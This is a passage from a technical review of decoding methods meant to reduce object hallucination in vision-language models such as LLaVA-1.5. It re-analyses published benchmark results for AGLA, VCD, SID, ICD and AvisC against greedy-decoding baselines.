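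How likely it is that AGLA's net gain of 41 questions is due to chance depends on how many answers it changed in total. If it changed 100, it must have corrected about 70 and made about 30 correct answers wrong, which would be very unlikely by chance. If it changed 400, the split would be about 220 to 180, and a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in 20. The result also covers only one model and one part of POPE. If An and colleagues chose α and β for their performance on these questions, the gain would somewhat overstate AGLA's benefit.

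An and colleagues also compared AGLA with OPERA on the whole of POPE. OPERA penalizes certain attention patterns during generation and is built on beam search (*Watch Closely*, 2025), so its answers don't depend on random draws. For LLaVA-1.5, AGLA's accuracy was 88.54% against OPERA's 87.53% in the random setting, 85.14% against 84.21% in the popular setting, and 81.13% against 80.88% in the adversarial setting. For InstructBLIP, AGLA led by 1.8 points in the adversarial setting. OPERA can't stand in for a greedy baseline because it makes other changes, but these results also suggest that AGLA's advantage over a method without sampling is around one point.

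### True and false positives

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether one method finds more of the objects that are present while the other rejects more of those that are absent. To check, we can use the published figures to calculate the true-positive rate (recall) and the false-positive rate (the share of absent objects for which the model answers Yes).

An and colleagues give precision and recall. Because half of POPE's questions are about present objects,

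false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

On MSCOCO questions in the random setting, AGLA has a recall of 76.87% and a precision of 97.52%, so its false-positive rate is 76.87 × 2.48 / 97.52, or 2.0%.

Yin and colleagues instead give accuracy and the yes-rate for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. Accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and 100% minus the false-positive rate, and the yes-rate is the average of the two rates themselves. Adding and subtracting these gives

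true-positive rate = accuracy + yes-rate − 50%

false-positive rate = yes-rate − accuracy + 50%

In the same setting, their accuracy is 87.1% and their yes-rate is 39.2%. This gives a true-positive rate of 87.1 + 39.2 − 50 = 76.3% and a false-positive rate of 39.2 − 87.1 + 50 = 2.1%. The table gives both rates, calculated the same way, for four sets of questions, with the true-positive rate first in each cell.

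| Questions | Sampling (An and colleagues) | Greedy (Yin and colleagues) | AGLA (An and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 72.8%, 6.2% | 76.3%, 2.1% | 76.9%, 2.0% |
| MSCOCO, popular | 72.8%, 9.0% | 76.2%, 4.6% | 76.9%, 4.6% |
| MSCOCO, adversarial | 72.8%, 14.8% | 76.2%, 9.0% | 76.8%, 9.0% |
| GQA, adversarial | 79.2%, 29.0% | 84.9%, 23.1% | 84.8%, 23.5% |

Greedy decoding and AGLA both find more of the present objects than sampling does and affirm fewer of the absent ones, by nearly the same amounts. On the MSCOCO questions, AGLA finds about 0.6 percentage points more of the present objects than greedy decoding, or roughly nine in 1,500, and its false-positive rates are practically identical. On the GQA questions, AGLA does slightly worse than greedy decoding on both measures.

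Different teams ran these experiments separately, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. But the two set-ups seem close. Yin and colleagues report 83.6% accuracy for greedy decoding on adversarial MSCOCO questions, and An and colleagues report 83.63%. Sampling on adversarial GQA questions gives the same two rates in both papers.

AGLA's gain also doesn't come from answering Yes more often. Across the nine combinations of image collection and setting, LLaVA-1.5's yes-rate changes by at most 1.4 points. On random MSCOCO questions, it goes from 39.5% to 39.4%, while InstructBLIP's falls from 48.5% to 42.9%. However, a stable yes-rate doesn't show that the model uses the image better, because removing unlucky random draws also corrects both wrong Yes and wrong No answers.

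Yin and colleagues also report greedy results for two of the other models that An and colleagues tested. The table compares them on the MSCOCO questions.

| Model | Setting | Sampling | AGLA | Greedy (Yin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Random | 83.31% | 87.26% | 86.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Popular | 82.47% | 86.46% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Adversarial | 80.00% | 84.56% | 84.3% |
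| Qwen-VL | Random | 83.17% | 84.60% | 85.9% |
| Qwen-VL | Popular | 82.76% | 84.40% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-VL | Adversarial | 82.00% | 82.70% | 84.0% |

AGLA scores 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than greedy decoding on the larger LLaVA-1.5, but 1.2 to 1.3 points lower on Qwen-VL. The Qwen-VL comparison is less reliable because Yin and colleagues used the chat version, while An and colleagues name only Qwen-VL. Still, neither comparison suggests that AGLA has a large advantage over greedy decoding.

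### Why published greedy scores differ

Other papers give quite different greedy scores for LLaVA-1.5. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports 89.07% on random MSCOCO questions and 79.27% on adversarial ones, and *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports 89.33% and 79.10%. Compared with these scores, AGLA would appear to gain more than four points on adversarial questions and lose more than one on random questions.

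The adversarial results in *Revisit What You See* imply a true-positive rate of 88.5% and a false-positive rate of 29.9%, compared with 76.2% and 9.0% in the runs of Yin and colleagues. LLaVA-1.5 answered Yes much more often in the *Revisit* runs, which lowers accuracy slightly when the absent objects are random and substantially when they are plausible. On adversarial GQA questions, accuracy with greedy decoding differs by nearly 13 points between the two papers (68.17% against 80.9%).

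The wording of the question is a likely cause. According to *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* (2025), papers add different instructions to POPE's questions, such as a request for a single word, and this changes the results substantially. A greedy baseline from another paper is therefore useful only if both papers used the same prompts. Similar yes-rates are some evidence that they did. On random MSCOCO questions, the yes-rate is 39.2% for Yin and colleagues' greedy decoding and 39.4% for AGLA.

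### Captions

An and colleagues measured CHAIR on captions for 100 MSCOCO images.

| Model and decoding | Sentence-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, sampling | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.2% | 102.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AGLA | 43.0% | 14.1% | 78.9% | 98.8 |
| InstructBLIP, sampling | 54.0% | 18.1% | 71.1% | 115.3 |
| InstructBLIP, AGLA | 49.0% | 12.1% | 72.5% | 104.4 |

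AGLA lowered both CHAIR scores relative to sampling without naming fewer real objects, so the gain did not come from more cautious captions. But for LLaVA-1.5, the eight-point fall at sentence level makes the change look larger than it was. The object-level score fell from 15.2% to 14.1%, which is a fall from 17.9 to 16.4 hallucinated objects for every 100 real ones. If the number of real objects mentioned rose in line with recall, the total number of hallucinated objects fell by only about 4%. The same calculation for InstructBLIP gives a fall of 36%.

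The sample is also small, and a difference of eight captions in 100 could be partly due to chance. All ten sentence-level scores in An and colleagues' comparison, including those for rival methods, are whole numbers. Averages of three runs on 100 images would be very unlikely to all be whole numbers, so these scores may come from single runs.

GPT-4 also rated answers on LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 questions about 24 varied images, higher with AGLA. On a scale of 1 to 10, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score rose from 2.61 with sampling to 3.83 with AGLA, and its detail score rose from 3.65 to 4.39. InstructBLIP's accuracy score rose from 2.82 to 4.59, and its detail score rose from 3.36 to 4.59. Greedy decoding by itself helps here too. Bendre and colleagues, using a different scale on the same questions, gave LLaVA-1.5 a score of 56.1 with sampling and 62.1 with greedy decoding.

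Their CHAIR results suggest that greedy decoding could account for AGLA's improvement on LLaVA-1.5. On 500 MSCOCO images, switching from sampling to greedy decoding lowered the sentence-level score from 57.4% to 50.0% and the object-level score from 17.3% to 13.9%. Subtracting the same 7.4 points from An and colleagues' sentence-level sampling baseline would give 43.6%, close to AGLA's 43.0%. This estimate is rough because the effect of greedy decoding varies with the set-up. Yin and colleagues found a fall of only 1.6 points, from 23.2% to 21.6%.

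AGLA's 43.0% is lower than the other greedy scores for LLaVA-1.5 with long captions, such as the 50.9% in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*. But An and colleagues also report a sampling score 6.4 points lower than Bendre and colleagues do, so their 100 images may have been easier. Caption length matters even more. Bendre and colleagues allow captions of up to 1,024 tokens, while *Watch Closely* stops them after 64. A similarly short limit may explain the low scores of Yin and colleagues. Cho and colleagues report the same CHAIR scores for AGLA as the original paper because they copied them instead of rerunning the method.

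### An independent rerun on captions

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) compared AGLA directly with greedy decoding on 500 MSCOCO images, with a limit of 512 tokens and AGLA's usual α and β. Besides LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, they tested LLaVA-NeXT, a 2024 successor to LLaVA-1.5.

| Model and decoding | Sentence-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | Recall | Average length |
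|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, greedy | 46.6% | 14.8% | 79.6% | 88.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AGLA | 55.2% | 14.7% | 78.2% | 101.3 |
| InstructBLIP, greedy | 50.8% | 15.9% | 75.7% | 102.1 |
| InstructBLIP, AGLA | 51.0% | 13.5% | 72.4% | 106.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, greedy | 33.0% | 9.1% | 64.7% | 173.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, AGLA | 29.6% | 8.2% | 59.4% | 173.2 |

For LLaVA-1.5, AGLA did worse than greedy decoding. It produced more captions with a hallucinated object and mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were actually in the image, even though its captions were longer. The object-level scores are almost equal, so AGLA probably spread about the same number of hallucinated objects over more captions.

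AGLA's results are better on InstructBLIP. If we again use recall to estimate how many real objects the captions mention, AGLA removed about 21% of the hallucinated objects and 4% of the real ones, although the number of captions with at least one error did not change. AGLA also appears to help InstructBLIP more than LLaVA-1.5 in An and colleagues' results.

For LLaVA-NeXT, AGLA lowered both CHAIR scores, but recall fell by 5.3 points. By the same estimate, the captions mentioned about 18% fewer hallucinated objects and 8% fewer real ones. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern "risk suppression", where a method lowers the hallucination score by making the model mention fewer objects. That can't be the whole explanation here, because AGLA removed a larger share of the hallucinated objects than of the real ones. Shorter captions can't explain the drops either, since the average length hardly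 changed.

They also ran both methods on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with detailed annotations of objects, attributes and relations. For LLaVA-1.5, the hallucination rate rose from 31.3% with greedy decoding to 36.7% with AGLA, while the share of annotated objects mentioned rose from 48.7% to 51.0%. For InstructBLIP, the hallucination rate fell from 38.2% to 35.1%, with almost no change in the share of objects mentioned. This is the clearest evidence that AGLA can improve on greedy decoding in captions. For LLaVA-NeXT, the hallucination rate was 50.3% with both methods.

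AGLA's code samples at a temperature of 1 by default, and Fazli and colleagues seem to have kept that setting for at least LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Their results are therefore a fair guide for choosing between AGLA as released and plain greedy decoding, but they may understate what the masked image contributes. Sampling could cause part of the harm to LLaVA-1.5, since even a filter with β at 0.5 allows many different captions. Running AGLA with greedy decoding on the same 500 images would separate the effect of sampling from that of the masked image.

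## Tests of whether subtraction targets hallucinated content

Contrastive decoding works as intended only if the degraded view favors hallucinated answers more strongly than the original image does. Yin and colleagues (2025), Bendre and colleagues (2026), and Chen and colleagues (2026), who built the CONCOR benchmark, tested this assumption. All three studies found that the assumption largely fails for VCD, but they disagree about other methods. None tested AGLA, though some of their objections also apply to it.

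### The methods under test

VCD makes the second view by adding noise to the image, and the studies cover three other methods. Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) keeps the image unchanged and adds a misleading instruction, such as "You are a confused objects detector".

After the language model's first few layers, *Self-Introspective Decoding* (SID; Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the image tokens that the model attends to least, which for LLaVA-1.5 are about 10% of all image tokens. When the question is about a cup in the foreground, most of the remaining tokens show the background. SID's second view is therefore roughly the reverse of AGLA's, although SID relies on the model's own attention and AGLA on a separate matching model.

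AvisC does nearly the opposite. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, argue that a few image tokens receive too much attention, while tokens that receive less often hold the details needed to recognize an object. AvisC keeps the heavily attended tokens, sets the rest to zero, and subtracts the resulting scores.

### A push towards Yes

Yin and colleagues ran VCD and SID on LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, so random sampling could not affect the results. The table shows two parts of POPE. Its columns for present and absent objects follow from the reported accuracies and yes-rates. The last two rows are sham methods designed to be unrelated to hallucination.

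| Method | MSCOCO random, accuracy | Yes when present | Yes when absent | GQA adversarial, accuracy | Yes when present | Yes when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 78.0% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| SID | 87.9% | 80.3% | 4.5% | 79.9% | 87.7% | 27.9% |
| Prompt asking for Yes | 87.6% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 25.4% |
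| Close calls become Yes | 89.6% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 76.4% | 92.3% | 39.5% |

VCD made the model answer Yes more often in both parts, whether or not the object was in the image. This raised accuracy on the random MSCOCO questions, where LLaVA-1.5 answers Yes too rarely, but the share of absent objects that the model affirmed also rose, from 2.1% to 7.8%. If hallucination means affirming an object that is not in the image, VCD increased it even though the benchmark score improved. On the adversarial GQA questions, the model already answered Yes slightly too often, so answering Yes more often lowered accuracy.

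The likely reason is that noise hides objects. Given only the noisy image, the model affirmed 1.5% of absent objects on the MSCOCO questions, slightly fewer than with the clear image, but it found only 54.9% of the objects that were present. The model therefore leans towards No when the image is noisy, and subtracting those scores pushes the answer towards Yes. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 counts four uncut fruits in the clear image, then three, two and zero as the noise increases. The direction of the effect may depend on the model, since Leng and colleagues' results imply that VCD made InstructBLIP affirm fewer absent objects.

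SID's second view also seems to lean towards No. On the MSCOCO questions, Yin and colleagues report a yes-rate of 23.6% and an accuracy of 79.0% for it. One of these figures must be wrong, because with balanced questions that yes-rate limits accuracy to 73.6%.

### Sham methods that match the gains

One sham method adds a sentence to the prompt that asks the model to answer Yes if possible. The other changes the answer to Yes whenever the probabilities of Yes and No are close. Neither runs the model on a second view, but changing close answers to Yes beat VCD by a point on random MSCOCO questions. On the larger LLaVA-1.5, the added prompt sentence reached 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD and 86.7% for greedy decoding. Both sham methods also lost accuracy on the adversarial GQA questions, as expected of methods that push answers towards Yes.

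Given these comparisons, a gain in POPE accuracy is poor evidence that subtraction reduces hallucination. Subtraction may also do something useful that the push towards Yes hides. Testing this would require comparing methods at the same yes-rate or checking which answers each method changes.

A third sham method addresses the gains reported under sampling. It keeps the plausibility constraint and drops the subtraction.

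| Method, with sampling | MSCOCO random | GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 83.6% | 75.1% |
| Constraint alone | 85.4% | 76.3% |
| VCD | 87.8% | 76.4% |
| ICD | 85.4% | 75.8% |
| SID | 86.6% | 76.3% |

On the GQA questions, the constraint alone gives 1.2 points of VCD's 1.3-point gain. Yin and colleagues conclude that it accounts for nearly all the improvement, but on random MSCOCO questions it gives only 1.8 of 4.2 points. Most of the remainder probably comes from the push towards Yes, which helps on those questions. So the constraint and the push towards Yes together explain the results better than either alone.

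For LLaVA-1.5 7B, ICD and the constraint have the same reported accuracy, F1 and yes-rate in all six MSCOCO and A-OKVQA settings, which is suspicious. Either ICD's subtraction changed almost nothing in these runs, or some of the figures come from the wrong run.

On benchmarks other than POPE, Yin and colleagues found that both methods made results worse under greedy decoding. VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MME's perception tasks from 1,475 to 1,390, and SID lowered it to 1,396. In captions, the sentence-level CHAIR score, which measures hallucination, rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID.

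### Removing the image completely

The push towards Yes may come more from noisy images than from subtraction itself. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) compared greedy decoding with two kinds of subtraction, question by question, on 2,400 MSCOCO questions from each POPE setting. For the second view, one kind used a noisy image and the other used no image.

| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial questions | Accuracy | Wrong Yes answers | Wrong No answers | Changes from No to Yes | Changes from Yes to No |
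|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 83.58% | 141 | 253 | – | – |
| Noisy image subtracted | 80.71% | 220 | 243 | 131 | 42 |
| No image subtracted | 84.50% | 125 | 247 | 22 | 32 |

Subtracting the scores for the noisy image again pushed answers towards Yes and made the model worse. Subtracting the scores the model gives without an image corrected 38 answers and spoiled 16. It changed answers in both directions and reduced both false Yes and false No answers. Shin chose the settings on separate questions, so this is fair evidence that subtraction can improve on greedy decoding without just making the model answer Yes more often. The net gain was small, at 22 questions in 2,400. On the newer LLaVA-NeXT, every change went from No to Yes, and false Yes answers rose.

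Neither kind of subtraction reduced hallucination in 500 captions. When the second view had no image, the object-level CHAIR score rose from 25.7% to 28.2% and captions became 16% shorter. Shin used a different list of object synonyms, so these scores are comparable only with each other.

### Whether the shift can tell right answers from wrong ones

Bendre and colleagues examined how far subtraction moves each answer. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 MSCOCO questions and kept those it answered Yes, which included about 260 hallucinations and 3,453 correct answers. For each one they calculated the shift, which is the margin for Yes on the original input minus the margin on the degraded input. With α at 1, contrastive decoding adds this shift to the original margin.

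A method that targets hallucinations should push hallucinated Yes answers away from Yes more than correct ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that the method pushes a randomly chosen hallucinated Yes answer further from Yes than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 means the shift is unrelated to hallucination.

| Method | AUC | Mean shift, hallucinated Yes | Mean shift, correct Yes | Hallucinated Yes answers pushed further towards Yes |
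|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD pushes nearly all Yes answers further towards Yes by similar amounts, and its AUC is indistinguishable from chance. To check that the test could detect a real effect, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift from the model's internal information about which objects are present, and this shift had an AUC of 0.89.

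SID and ICD do better than chance, but the researchers call the relationship too weak to be useful because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the shift. That figure is misleadingly low because only 7% of the Yes answers are hallucinations, and with such an uneven split even a strong relationship explains little of the variation. If the shifts follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.69 means the two groups' averages are about 0.7 standard deviations apart, and hallucination would then explain only 3% of the variation. For the artificial shift, it would explain only about 16%.

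A better objection to SID is that it pushes both correct and hallucinated answers towards Yes. It pushes correct answers 1.5 further, which widens the gap between the two groups, but most hallucinated answers also become more certain. ICD mostly moves answers in the right direction, but its average shifts for the two groups differ by only 0.11. The median margin is 3.16, so ICD can rarely change a greedy answer.

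Bendre and colleagues attribute the weak selectivity to information that remains in the degraded views. A simple classifier they trained on the model's internal states could still tell present objects from absent ones, with an AUC of 0.78 for VCD's second view, 0.80 for SID's and 0.94 for ICD's. Subtracting one view's scores from the other's tends to cancel information that both views contain.

With no image in the second view, there is no such information to cancel. Shin found that the image's effect on the probability of Yes separated wrong from right Yes answers with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.91. But without an image, the second view depends only on the question, so most of this separation probably comes from the original view. A model tends to be less certain when it is wrong, and subtracting a roughly fixed amount preserves that difference. This may explain why subtraction corrected so few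 answers despite the high AUC.

### One constant for every question

To test whether the differences in shift between questions matter, Bendre and colleagues replaced the shift with a constant, which does not depend on the image, and added it to every greedy margin. The best constant, +0.84, gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. They chose the constant on the same 9,000 questions they tested it on, but fitting one number to that many questions can have inflated the accuracy only slightly.

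They also replaced each method's shifts with that method's average shift. This raised accuracy to 86.48% for VCD and 86.43% for SID, and lowered it slightly for ICD, to 84.93%. For VCD and SID, tailoring the shift to each image was therefore less accurate than moving all the margins by the same amount.

This is strong evidence against the two methods as people normally use them, but it is less conclusive about whether SID's shift carries useful information. SID might push too far towards Yes overall while still separating right from wrong answers better than the original margins do. Giving SID its own best constant would test this. If SID with a constant beat greedy decoding with a constant, the second view would have added useful information.

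### Captions and random noise

Bendre and colleagues tested VCD and SID on captions, using sampling and the usual constraint (β = 0.1). The table gives sentence-level CHAIR scores for 500 images; lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
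| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. Comparing VCD and SID with the constraint alone is more informative, because all three use sampling and the constraint alone lacks only the subtraction. VCD did worse than the constraint alone on every model. SID did better than the constraint alone on LLaVA-1.5 but about six points worse on Qwen2.5-VL.

Finally, the researchers replaced the subtracted amount with random numbers of similar size. For LLaVA-1.5, VCD's score fell from 57.2% to 51.4%, and SID's barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.5%. Random numbers contain no information about which objects are hallucinated, so subtracting them should do no better than the constraint alone, which scored 53.4%. Subtracting them scored about two points better, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. SID's 1.6-point advantage over the constraint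 could therefore also be chance.

### Choosing among five objects

In CONCOR, the model picks which of five objects is in the picture, which avoids any bias toward answering Yes or No. Chen and colleagues wrote one question for each of 2,000 MSCOCO images, with one true option and four false ones. For a photograph with a backpack, the false options were a person (which often appears with the objects in the picture), a dining table (which suits the scene), a zebra (which does not suit the scene), and a sink (chosen at random).

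They computed what they call the Contrastive Grounding Margin from the options' scores before applying the plausibility constraint. This margin is the true option's lead over the average false option in the original view, minus the same lead in the degraded view. Subtraction multiplies this difference, M_orig − M_deg, by α, so a positive value means that subtraction favors the true option.

| Method | Mean grounding margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
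|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

For LLaVA-1.5, VCD favored the false options more than half the time, and a stronger subtraction made its results worse. ICD's adjustments were small but nearly always in the right direction, so tripling the subtraction strength α helped. SID's adjustments were larger and less reliable. At α = 1, SID corrected 288 answers but introduced 81 errors, while ICD corrected 135 and introduced 8. Raising α to 3 increased both SID's corrections and its errors, and accuracy fell.

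SID and AvisC also had positive average margins on the larger LLaVA-1.5 and on both sizes of InstructBLIP. ICD's good result did not carry over. On the larger InstructBLIP, only 5.6% of its margins were positive, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. On LLaVA-1.5, the four methods ranked in the same order with photographs from two other collections.

### Better answers or luckier draws

A high grounding margin is hard to interpret because even a useless second view can produce one. If the second view gives all five options the same score, M_deg is zero and the grounding margin equals the original lead, which is positive whenever the model already favors the truth. Subtracting such a view only multiplies the original margins by 1 + α, so the preferred answer does not change. A second view that is just a less confident version of the original has the same effect, but milder.

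This affects the accuracy figures because Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of using greedy decoding. They asked each question with the options in five orders and counted it as correct if at least three of the five sampled answers were right. Their counts of corrected answers therefore include both questions where subtraction changed the model's preferred option and questions where it only made the model more likely to sample the right answer.

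For example, suppose a model gives the true option a probability of 50% and each false option 12.5%, whatever order the options are in. Without subtraction, greedy decoding would always choose the true option, while sampling would have a 50% chance of getting at least three of five answers right, which counts as a pass. Subtracting a useless view with α at 1 raises the true option's probability to 80% and sampling's chance of passing to 94%. With α at 3, the true option gets 98%, and sampling almost always passes.

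ICD and AvisC follow this pattern: their margins are almost all positive, and their accuracy rises with α. Some of their gain may be real, but there is no way to tell how much without a greedy baseline. SID and VCD, however, lose accuracy at an α of 3. Simple sharpening would be unlikely to cause this when the model ranks the right answer first on most questions, so the losses suggest that these methods do change which option ranks first.

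Chen and colleagues also cite POPE results as a sign that AvisC suppresses hallucination. Averaged over the three MSCOCO settings, AvisC raised the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5 found from 74.4% to 76.0%, and lowered the share of absent objects it reported as present from 8.1% to 7.0%. But the baseline again used sampling, and greedy decoding improves both figures too. In Bendre and colleagues' runs, LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding found 76.7% of present objects and reported 5.7% of absent ones as present. Their prompts may have differed, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) points out that evaluations also differ in how they read off Yes and No. Still, nothing in this comparison suggests that AvisC improves on greedy decoding.

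A high grounding margin doesn't guarantee better captions either. AvisC had the highest margin, but its hallucination rate on AMBER was 48.0%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary sampling, 40.2% for ICD and 39.0% for SID. This may be partly because AvisC changes the early text in ways that encourage later mistakes. When ordinary decoding continued from an opening written with AvisC, its hallucination rate was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% when it continued from its own opening.

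### Why the two 2026 studies disagree about SID and ICD

SID pushes most hallucinated Yes answers in the wrong direction according to Bendre and colleagues, but favors the truth on three quarters of the questions in CONCOR. Both results can be right, because losing image evidence affects yes/no questions and choices among objects differently. When SID removes most of the image, the model becomes more likely to say that any given object is absent, so subtracting its scores pushes yes/no answers towards Yes. In a choice among five objects, this shift affects all five and largely cancels, leaving only the extra drop in the true object's score.

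In the yes/no data, SID similarly moved correct Yes answers by 1.50 more than hallucinated ones, not far from its average grounding margin of 1.28. The difference was only 0.28 for VCD and 0.11 for ICD.

The captioning data of Bendre and colleagues suggest the same thing. They picked out the objects among the ten highest-scoring words at each step and counted how often subtraction raised their scores. The scores of real and hallucinated objects mostly moved in the same direction, which they took as evidence that the methods don't distinguish the two. But raising every word's score by the same amount doesn't affect the model's choice of word, so the test should compare how much each kind of object rises. On average, SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones, by 0.70 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.34 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.66 on InternVL3. For VCD and ICD, the differences were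 all below 0.1 in either direction. Real objects probably start with higher scores, so some of SID's advantage may again come from sharpening.

The two studies disagree mostly about the size of ICD's effect. In both, its adjustments on LLaVA-1.5 tend to be in the right direction but small. Under sampling, even a slight increase in the correct option's probability produces some extra correct answers, so ICD gains 6.4 points in CONCOR. Under greedy decoding, a small adjustment affects the output only if it changes which answer has the highest probability.

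### Evidence from the methods' own developers

The VCD, ICD, SID and AvisC teams do not seem to have published replies to these criticisms. But Huo and colleagues had already raised part of the objection in 2024, as an argument for SID. They found that without the plausibility constraint, VCD and ICD did worse than ordinary sampling, while SID still did better. On adversarial MSCOCO questions, accuracy was 78.7% with sampling, 76.2% with VCD, 75.4% with ICD and 82.2% with SID.

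Huo and colleagues also compared SID with greedy decoding and, unlike Yin and colleagues, found large gains. On LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 79.3% to 83.3%, and the sentence-level CHAIR score fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. Their greedy scores imply that LLaVA-1.5 answered Yes to about 29% of adversarial questions about absent objects, compared with 9% in the baseline of Yin and colleagues, so SID had many more false Yes answers to correct.

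However, their POPE figures for SID are inconsistent. Its accuracy and F1 under greedy decoding imply that the model found about 91% of present objects in the random setting and 79% in the adversarial one. Both settings use the same questions about present objects, and the model should answer them the same way each time under greedy decoding. VCD's figures have a similar gap, 89% against 81%, while those for plain greedy decoding agree to within a percentage point. At least some of the results for the contrastive methods must therefore be wrong or come from different set-ups. The caption results don't have this problem and remain the best evidence that SID can improve on greedy decoding, although Yin and colleagues found the opposite.

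### Which objections apply to AGLA

The objection about sampling and the plausibility constraint applies fully to AGLA. AGLA uses the same kind of baseline, and its usual β of 0.5 filters much more strictly than the 0.1 used in most of these tests. Adding the two sets of scores also sharpens the distribution, so AGLA would improve on sampling even without the constraint.

Subtraction's push towards Yes does not apply to AGLA, which adds the second view's scores and so keeps that view's bias instead of reversing it. If black patches make objects harder to see, as noise does, AGLA should answer Yes less often, but LLaVA-1.5's yes-rate hardly changed with AGLA. A general push towards Yes also cannot easily explain AGLA's 1.37-point lead over the baseline for LLaVA-1.5 on adversarial MSCOCO questions, with both using greedy decoding. On those questions, the two sham methods of Yin and colleagues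 gained at most 0.1 points with the 7B version of the model and 0.2 with the 13B version.

The cancellation that Bendre and colleagues describe also works differently with addition, which reinforces any information both views contain about whether the object is present, along with any mistakes they share.

Of these teams, Huo and colleagues came closest to testing addition. Instead of subtracting the scores for the least attended image tokens, they added those for the most attended ones. Compared with greedy decoding on the original image, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 89.1% on random questions and from 79.1% to 80.1% on adversarial ones. These gains are of the same order as AGLA's over greedy decoding. But Huo and colleagues' formula gives the original scores a weight of 1 − α. If they kept α at 1, as they did when subtracting, the original scores had zero weight and the result came only from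 the most attended tokens.

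## Tasks, errors and models for which masking helps or harms

AGLA blacks out the parts of an image that seem least relevant to the question. This can prevent a hallucination only if those parts caused it. The misleading part sometimes looks the most relevant, so AGLA keeps it. AGLA can also remove parts that the model needs to answer the question.

### Confusable objects and misleading context

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 MSCOCO images and recorded its attention as it named each object. In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image was highest, the model attended to the image about as strongly for hallucinated objects as for real ones. This counts against the idea that models attend too little to the image overall when they hallucinate. It doesn't contradict An and colleagues, who argue that the attention goes to the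 wrong places.

The researchers then used the "logit lens", which translates the internal vector of an image token into a word by applying the model's output layer to it. When the model correctly named a suitcase, the patches it attended to most translated into "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended most to a blurry patch of ground, which did not translate into anything like a phone.

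Finally, they masked the most attended patches and had the model write the description again. Some hallucinations disappeared. For example, the model stopped mentioning a bowl once the round, ceramic-like area it had mistaken for one was masked. Other hallucinations survived, and the model's attention moved elsewhere. A typical case is a microwave mentioned in a kitchen that has none, because the kitchen itself suggests one. On LLaVA-1.5, the hallucinations that disappeared were about twice as common as those that survived.

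That ratio may overstate the role of confusable areas. Any change to the image can alter an early word in the description and everything after it, so some hallucinations will vanish whichever patches are hidden. Masking random patches of the same size would give a baseline.

AGLA should handle the two kinds of error differently. If the question is about a bowl, BLIP-ITM will probably match "bowl" most strongly to the ceramic-like area. AGLA would then keep that area and hide its surroundings, and adding the masked image's scores would strengthen the hallucination. Subtracting the scores for an image without the ceramic-like area would also strengthen it, because the model is less likely to report a bowl in that image. AGLA can reduce the microwave hallucination if it hides the counter and cupboards.

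In principle, AGLA suits the less common kind of error. The proportions are probably different on POPE, whose adversarial questions target co-occurrence. In captioning, the misleading context may also be in the text the model has already written, which masking the image can't remove.

Wang and colleagues use a different remedy for each kind of error. Their method first checks every object in the description and flags it if none of the most attended image patches translates into a word with a similar meaning. It found 80% of the hallucinated objects, and 79% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. An earlier detector based on the amount of attention found 72% of the hallucinated objects, and 65% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated.

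The method then masks the areas behind all flagged objects and generates a new description, a step called High-Attention Regions Masking, or HARM. If a flagged object is still there, Visual Evidence Enhanced Decoding (VEED) generates the description again with the scores

s(y) = (1 − α) · z_vis(y) + α · z_mask(y)

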